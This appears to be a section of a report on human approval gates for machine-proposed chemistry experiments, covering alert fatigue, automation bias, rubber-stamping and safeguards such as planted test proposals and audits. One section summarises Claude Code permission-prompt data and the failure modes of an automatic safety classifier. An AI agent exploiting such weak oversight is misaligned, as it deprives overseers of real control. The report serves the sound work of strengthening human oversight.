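The studies in van der Sijs's thesis partly support the second view. In two of them, 36.5 and 39 per cent of the alerts were false alarms. In one of these, independent reviewers agreed with 95.6 per cent of the doctors' decisions to override a valid alert. In the other, which concerned doses for patients with kidney problems, doctors overrode 48 per cent of the correct alerts. Across three studies, patients suffered adverse events after 2.3 to 6 per cent of overrides. In the two of these that assessed whether the events were preventable, preventable events followed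 at most 0.8 per cent of overrides.

Even when most overrides are right, some can be serious mistakes. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, but the doctor had not acted in those cases.

The same problem makes a gate's approval rate hard to interpret. A chemist who approved all 104 flagged proposals without reading them would be right about 96 per cent of the time. A careful chemist who caught 80 per cent of the hazards and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the safe proposals would approve 92 per cent of the 104.

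Telling justified overrides from mistaken ones requires knowing the correct response to each alert. Van der Sijs and her colleagues used a simulation in which the correct responses were known. In it, 18 junior doctors entered 36 orders in a noisy room under time pressure. The software showed 13 alerts, of which the doctors should have overridden seven and acted on six. They handled 30 per cent of the alerts incorrectly, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for a wrong reason. About a quarter of the doctors showed signs of alert fatigue.

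### Alarm limits in control rooms

The best-known numerical guidance on how many alarms an industrial plant operator can handle comes from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares these figures with actual alarm rates in industry.

| | EEMUA guidance | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
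| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

*Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the control-system maker Emerson, says that the EEMUA guide and the ISA-18.2 standard treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. It adds that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The targets are therefore informed judgements rather than experimentally measured limits.

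A laboratory should not use these figures as a quota for reviews. EEMUA's 144 alarms a day is six an hour, and at 13 minutes per review, each hour's proposals would take 78 minutes to review. An operator often responds to an alarm with a known action, whereas a chemist has to work out whether an unfamiliar reaction is safe.

IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. A laboratory could apply a similar test to its triggers by asking what the chemist might do differently after seeing the flag. If nobody can name anything, the system should log the flag instead of sending it to the chemist.

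### Permission prompts from AI coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents face a decision closer to an approval gate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before running a command and wait for the answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

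Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

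This is the most direct evidence here that reviewers miss more as prompts accumulate, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

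### How far this applies to chemists

A chemist would usually see fewer flags than a control-room operator, but the total can still be large. Seven or eight a day comes to about 2,700 a year on a platform that runs continuously, or about 700 on one that is busy about a quarter of the time, as RoboChem-Flex was. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received 966 drug alerts a year, plus more than 4,000 reminders.

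A reviewer who designed the campaign may recognise a false alarm quickly, but can still have lapses of attention. Van der Sijs cites a British study in which 57 per cent of prescribing errors happened when doctors had a suitable plan but carried it out incorrectly because they were busy or had been interrupted.

Held proposals differ from hospital alerts mainly in that the experiment cannot run until a chemist approves it, whereas a doctor can dismiss a pop-up in a second and continue. The chemist can also choose when to read the proposal. This may help, because hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed badly timed alerts quickly, such as those that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. But a hold also leaves equipment idle, which gives the chemist a reason to approve quickly.

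The arithmetic of false alarms applies to any approval gate. It is also plausible that chemists pay less attention after many false alarms, since doctors and programmers seem to. But the effect could be much larger or smaller in chemists, and a laboratory would have to measure it by planting hazardous proposals among those sent for review.

### Severity tiers

Laboratories can protect reviewers' attention by ranking flags by the worst credible outcome and treating the most serious ones differently. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarizes a 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues that compared two hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe drug interaction alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, and 34 per cent at the hospital that did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways. If the tiered software also refused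 to continue after a severe alert, the 100 per cent acceptance would be due to the block rather than the clinicians' attention.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that in one hospital's three-tier system, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2 per cent, and reminders about 1 per cent. Some types of problem were more likely to get through because the hospital had downgraded them to reminders.

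Adding a label may not be enough. When van der Sijs and her colleagues added a seriousness level to the text of drug alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts.

Tiers are risky because a hazard could be put in the wrong one. According to a paper by the automation company ABB, EEMUA recommends giving about 5 per cent of alarms high priority and 15 per cent medium priority. If a laboratory divided its 104 flags this way, about 83 would have low priority. A hazard that the software wrongly placed among them would probably get very little attention, or none if the platform could run low-priority experiments without waiting.

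### Merging repeated flags

Ancker and colleagues found that about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert the first time overrode the repeats 99.9 per cent of the time. This suggests that repeats add very little, although the researchers did not test removing them.

An optimizer often searches around a promising result, which can produce many similar proposals. If it proposes ten runs at 1.5 M between 80 and 98 °C, the platform could combine them into one request. The request should show the worst-case temperature for the hottest run, about 223 °C, because the chemist would be approving that run too.

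Merging flags can hide important differences between runs. One of the ten runs might use a new bottle of reagent or set off a second trigger for another reason. In the Rotterdam simulation, doctors several times overrode an alert without noticing it when it appeared second on the same screen. The platform should therefore merge flags only if they have the same cause and materials, and send a separate request for any additional hazard.

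### Approving a campaign instead of each run

A chemist who approves a whole campaign makes one decision instead of dozens, and may give it more thought. There is no direct evidence for this from chemistry. The nearest is Anthropic's finding that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they want a different result, so the figures do not show that they are better at finding dangers in plans than in individual requests.

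A broad approval can let through too much. By June 2026, almost half of the active command-line users in the same data had created rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A chemist tired of solvent flags could similarly approve "any solvent" for the rest of a campaign. That would let through every new combination described earlier, including those nobody has looked up.

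### Screening flags with software first

A laboratory could have a second program check each flag and pass only the doubtful ones to the chemist. Anthropic built its automatic check for Claude Code this way. A fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding a slower model to re-examine the blocked actions cut wrong blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

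If a second check changed the chemistry example in the same proportions, false alarms per 1,000 proposals would fall from 99.5 to about 5, and flagged hazards from 4.5 to 4. The chemist would review about 9 proposals instead of 104, and nearly half would be hazardous. Hazards that never reach the chemist would double, from 0.5 to 1. The second check would be worthwhile if the chemist caught 80 per cent of the hazards on the short list but less than about 71 per cent of those on the long one.

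No chemical screening program has been shown to perform this well. Anthropic says its own check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A chemical screen could make the same mistake by treating an earlier approval of a similar reaction as permission for a new one. The screen should therefore never be able to release a proposal that uses a new reagent or has a severe worst case.

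### Removing triggers that never change a decision

Some triggers may have no effect beyond producing flags. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55 per cent of the doctors surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. The hospital removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. In a study cited by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after a hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts.

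It is harder to agree on which alerts to remove. Van der Sijs and her colleagues asked 18 doctors and six pharmacists about 24 drug-interaction alerts that doctors at their hospital often overrode. No more than 13 of the 24 respondents supported switching off any one alert throughout the hospital. Respondents were more likely to want an alert removed if doctors overrode it often, but its official severity rating made no difference. Some of their reasons, such as an alert being well known, were poor from a safety standpoint.

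A laboratory could make the same mistake with a trigger for a rare but severe hazard. If a chemist has approved 100 proposals from one trigger and all of them ran safely, the hazard rate among its flags could still be as high as 3 per cent, which is 40 times the review threshold in the earlier cost example. The chemist may also have approved all 100 without reading them because of alert fatigue, which would make the trigger look useless. Before removing the trigger, the laboratory should have a second chemist review a sample of those proposals without seeing the first chemist's decisions.

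## Rubber-stamping: when approval is given without judgement

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without judging it independently, and even a chemist who reviews only one proposal a week can do it. Alert fatigue makes it more likely but is not the only cause. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts.

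*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the first group, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

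Nobody appears to have published a study of how many hazards chemists miss when they review machine-proposed experiments. The closest evidence is the AutoLabs test, in which one engineer who knew the robot well missed several errors. Studies from medicine, aviation and visual search suggest that a chemist might approve an experiment too easily because they trust a system that is usually right, rarely see a real hazard, know too little to object, or want the experiment to go ahead.

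### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or in place of one's own check. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most studies find clinicians perform better overall with decision software, but that people often overlook the new errors it introduces. The habit is hard to notice because trusting the software is usually the right choice.

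*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. A chemist makes an error of omission by checking only the heat release that the software flagged and overlooking the gas that the reaction produces. It is an error of commission to approve a mixture because the software labels it compatible, despite a warning in the data sheet.

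*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
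|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each drop may come from losing useful help. But wrong advice can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than with no AI.

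At a gate, the optimizer's proposal acts as a recommendation to run the experiment. If the last 50 proposals ran well, the chemist will expect the next one to run well too, although it may use conditions that none of the 50 tested. Distraction makes this worse when the chemist reviews proposals between their own experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

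Chemists may still do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used specialists doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find the bias in such specialists found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the answer.

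*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial in which general cardiologists supervised an AI model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses. They usually caught such statements, and together with AMIE they made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5 per cent is the cardiologists' own count, so it leaves out any they missed.

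### Rare hazards

People are also more likely to miss things that they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an image-search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. This low-prevalence effect depends on the share of cases that contain a target, so reducing the number of reviews does not remove it.

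In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

The 30 per cent figure does not transfer to chemists, because reading a recipe and reasoning about it is different from looking for a shape among other shapes. But the chemist's task resembles medical screening, where radiologists also look for something rare (three or four cancers in every 1,000 women screened) and each image stays on the screen until they choose to move on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Having enough time therefore does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch every problem.

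Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that earlier studies did not eliminate the effect by forcing people to wait before answering or by showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. A countdown before the "approve" button becomes active is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Raising the trigger's cut-off may help, because a larger share of the proposals held for the chemist to review will be hazardous, but more hazardous proposals will also go unreviewed.

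### Too little knowledge to object

A reviewer needs a reason to reject a proposal, and one who cannot think of any may approve it by default. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, less experienced radiologists followed the wrong suggestions far more often than experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output, and that people defer more as the output gets harder to check.

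Rubber-stamping is a serious problem for a gate because the most unfamiliar proposals are also the hardest to check. If nobody has measured the heat of a new reaction, even an expert may have no basis for approving or rejecting it. The reviewer therefore needs a third option, "not enough information", which keeps the proposal on hold until someone has done the calorimetry or asked a specialist.

Having the software explain its assessment may not help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. Measurements that the chemist can check independently are more useful.

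### A reviewer who gains from approval

A reviewer may know enough to object to a proposal and still prefer to approve it. In the earlier cost example, running a proposal without further review breaks even at a risk of about 0.2 per cent. Suppose the reviewer gets the full benefit of the result but bears only a tenth of the loss, because the university or an injured colleague bears the rest. That reviewer's break-even risk is about 2 per cent. The reviewer could study every proposal carefully and still approve some that are ten times as risky as the laboratory would accept.

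No study here measures this effect in chemists, but incentives change how well people search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. A laboratory could give reviewers credit for hazards they find, but it should not expect this to cancel the low-prevalence effect.

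### What a 99 per cent approval rate can mean

Suppose that a reviewer approves 99 per cent of the proposals held at the gate. If h is the share of held proposals that are hazardous, d the chance that the reviewer catches a hazard and f the chance that the reviewer rejects a safe proposal, then

approval rate = 1 − hd − (1 − h)f

The laboratory knows the approval rate but not the three quantities that produce it, and very different gates can have the same rate. In the table, each reviewer approves 990 of 1,000 proposals. A hazardous proposal is one that a full assessment would have rejected.

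| Gate | Hazardous proposals held | Hazards rejected | Safe proposals rejected | Hazards approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, weak trigger | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Idle reviewer, good trigger | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Reviewer who rejects only to save expensive reagents | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Of the proposals held for the idle reviewer, 10 per cent are hazardous, compared with 1 per cent of those held for the careful reviewer, so the idle reviewer has the better trigger. With that trigger, a careful reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the hazards would approve about 92 per cent of the proposals. A high approval rate may therefore mean that few proposals were hazardous or that the reviewer missed most of the hazards.

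Accidents may not reveal the difference for a long time, since a risky reaction can run well many times before the cooling fails.

Setting a minimum rejection rate would not solve the problem. Under some of the guidance Green surveyed, decisions count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If a laboratory required reviewers to reject at least 5 per cent of proposals, the careful reviewer in the table would have to reject 40 more, nearly all of them safe. The idle reviewer could comply by rejecting every twentieth proposal unread.

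### Does the gate protect people or shift the blame?

Green examined 41 policies and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that help judges decide whom to detain before trial. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. People follow bad advice, override good advice, and find it harder to evaluate a prediction than to make one themselves. The policies then do harm by giving agencies a reason to adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust without human oversight.

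They also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed the investigators and said the technology had not failed, although he had admitted it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the investigators, since they decided to use it.

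A laboratory might let an optimizer go outside the validated envelope only because a chemist approves each proposal. If the chemist signs every approval but catches almost nothing, the laboratory is taking more risk than it would have taken without the gate, because it would then have kept the optimizer inside the envelope.

Part of Green's argument is weaker in chemistry. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the officials who then have to check it. An optimizer usually predicts yield, while the chemist judges hazard, which the optimizer may not model. Green also objects that even perfect oversight would legitimize algorithms that violate people's rights, but this concern hardly applies to a choice of solvent and temperature.

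Tobias and Wahab, however, point out that someone has to be liable for an accident. Responsibility may also make reviewers more careful. According to *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, participants in earlier flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

However, a name on a form is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Suppose one of the experiments approved in the 99 per cent example bursts a reactor. It is fair to hold the chemist responsible if they had the heat data, enough time and the authority to refuse but did not read the request, but not if the data were missing, 50 requests had arrived at once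 and the group leader had complained about idle equipment.

In both cases, the group leader is responsible for relying on a gate without knowing whether it worked. A laboratory should therefore name one person responsible for each decision and another responsible for the trigger, the workload and the reviewer's measured performance.

Green goes further and proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. A university's safety committee could ask for the same evidence about oversight before it allows an optimizer to run experiments outside validated conditions. The results of test proposals and audits could count as evidence, but a 99 per cent approval rate would not.

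### Judging the hazard before seeing the software's answer

One remedy is to have the chemist record a judgement before seeing the software's hazard prediction. The platform would show the reagents, quantities, conditions and measured heat data, and ask the chemist for the worst credible outcome and a provisional decision. It would then show why the trigger held the proposal and what hazard the software predicts.

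Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved the results of people working with algorithms. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured how much evidence people needed to accept something. Without a recommendation, participants kept a strict standard. Designs that gave recommendations made them more willing to accept, and ordinary measures of performance did not reveal the change. The participants were not specialists and each judged only 20 cases, so the effect on chemists could be smaller.

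If this remedy adds five minutes to each of the 104 reviews in the alert-fatigue example, the chemist spends almost nine more hours on reviews every two weeks. The remedy fails if the chemist types "low risk" every time to get to the next screen. It also cannot hide the fact that the optimizer proposed the experiment.

Another method leaves the recommendation visible but warns people about doubtful ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested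 both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. A chemist might start deferring to the traffic light, which would be dangerous if all the models lacked the same chemical knowledge.

### Written reasons

Some agencies require officials who override an algorithm to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. The same rule at an approval gate could make rubber-stamping worse, because the chemist would have to write an explanation to reject a proposal but only click a button to approve it. The gate should therefore require a reason for approvals as well as rejections.

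The platform could require an answer to a specific question, such as "What happens if the cooling fails while the reactor is full?", which is harder to complete without thinking than an empty comment box. For the proposal at 100 °C and 2 M, the chemist would have to explain why a possible rise to 267 °C is acceptable. Each answer takes a few minutes and gives auditors something to check. Answers are of little use if the chemist pastes in last week's text or has a language model write them, so the platform should change the question to suit the hazard.

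### Test proposals with known hazards

The laboratory can also mix proposals known to be hazardous in with the real ones. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly performance falls too low need more training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such cases also improve detection. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10 per cent of ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with a known target and feedback, the students found 75.6 per cent of the targets in the ordinary trials, up from 68.0 per cent. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback alone. *Individual differences predict low prevalence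 visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets had also caused more false alarms in an earlier study, but Becker and colleagues found no such increase.

The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the tests left out. In another experiment with 160 students, those who saw only one of the two letters in the added trials got no better at finding the other. If all of a laboratory's tests involve overheating, its chemists may therefore get no better at noticing incompatible reagents or a missing stirring command. The tests should cover every kind of hazard that the gate is supposed to catch.

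A few hazardous test proposals are enough to expose a reviewer who approves without judgement. Someone who approves 99 per cent of proposals at random has a 97 per cent chance of missing all three hazards in three tests, while a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of hazards has a less than 1 per cent chance of missing all three. Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes many more tests. If a reviewer catches eight hazards out of ten, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

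At $50 per review, one test a week would cost about $2,600 a year, plus the time of an expert who can write test proposals with plausible hazards. Reviewers may learn to recognise the expert's style and catch the tests without getting better at judging real proposals. The most dangerous failure would be for a reviewer to approve a test and the platform to run it, so the control software must be unable to execute any test proposal, even an approved one.

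### A second reviewer outside the project

A second reviewer with no stake in the result addresses the conflict of interest. If two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of hazards and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of hazards will get past both, though colleagues may share blind spots, which would raise that figure.

Evidence is mixed on whether pairs do better than individuals. In the flight simulations described in *Check the box!*, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which using two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Working together may be part of the problem, because each person can rely on the other. The second chemist should therefore decide without seeing the first chemist's answer.

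An independent reviewer, such as a colleague from another group, may have no stake in the result but too little experience of the chemistry to object. A reactive-safety specialist, like the one at Dow, would be better, but many university departments may not have one. A second review also doubles the labour and may add another night's delay.

### Auditing approved runs

In an audit, another chemist reassesses a random sample of approved proposals without seeing how the runs turned out. Hiding the results is important because a good yield makes a risky decision look sound.

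Auditing 30 approvals at 13 minutes each would take about six and a half hours. For the idle reviewer in the table, who approved 99 hazards among 990 proposals, a sample of that size has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one hazard. The chance is about 27 per cent for the reviewer who rejects only to save reagents and 6 per cent for the careful reviewer. An audit that finds no hazards can therefore largely rule out an idle reviewer, but not one who misses ten hazards in 1,000. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every hazard in the sample.

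Audits also come too late to protect the runs they examine, but they can protect later runs if the laboratory acts on the findings. When an audit finds a hazard, the laboratory should hold similar proposals that the same reviewer has approved but the platform has not yet run. It should also remove the audited run's conditions from the validated envelope if someone has already added them.
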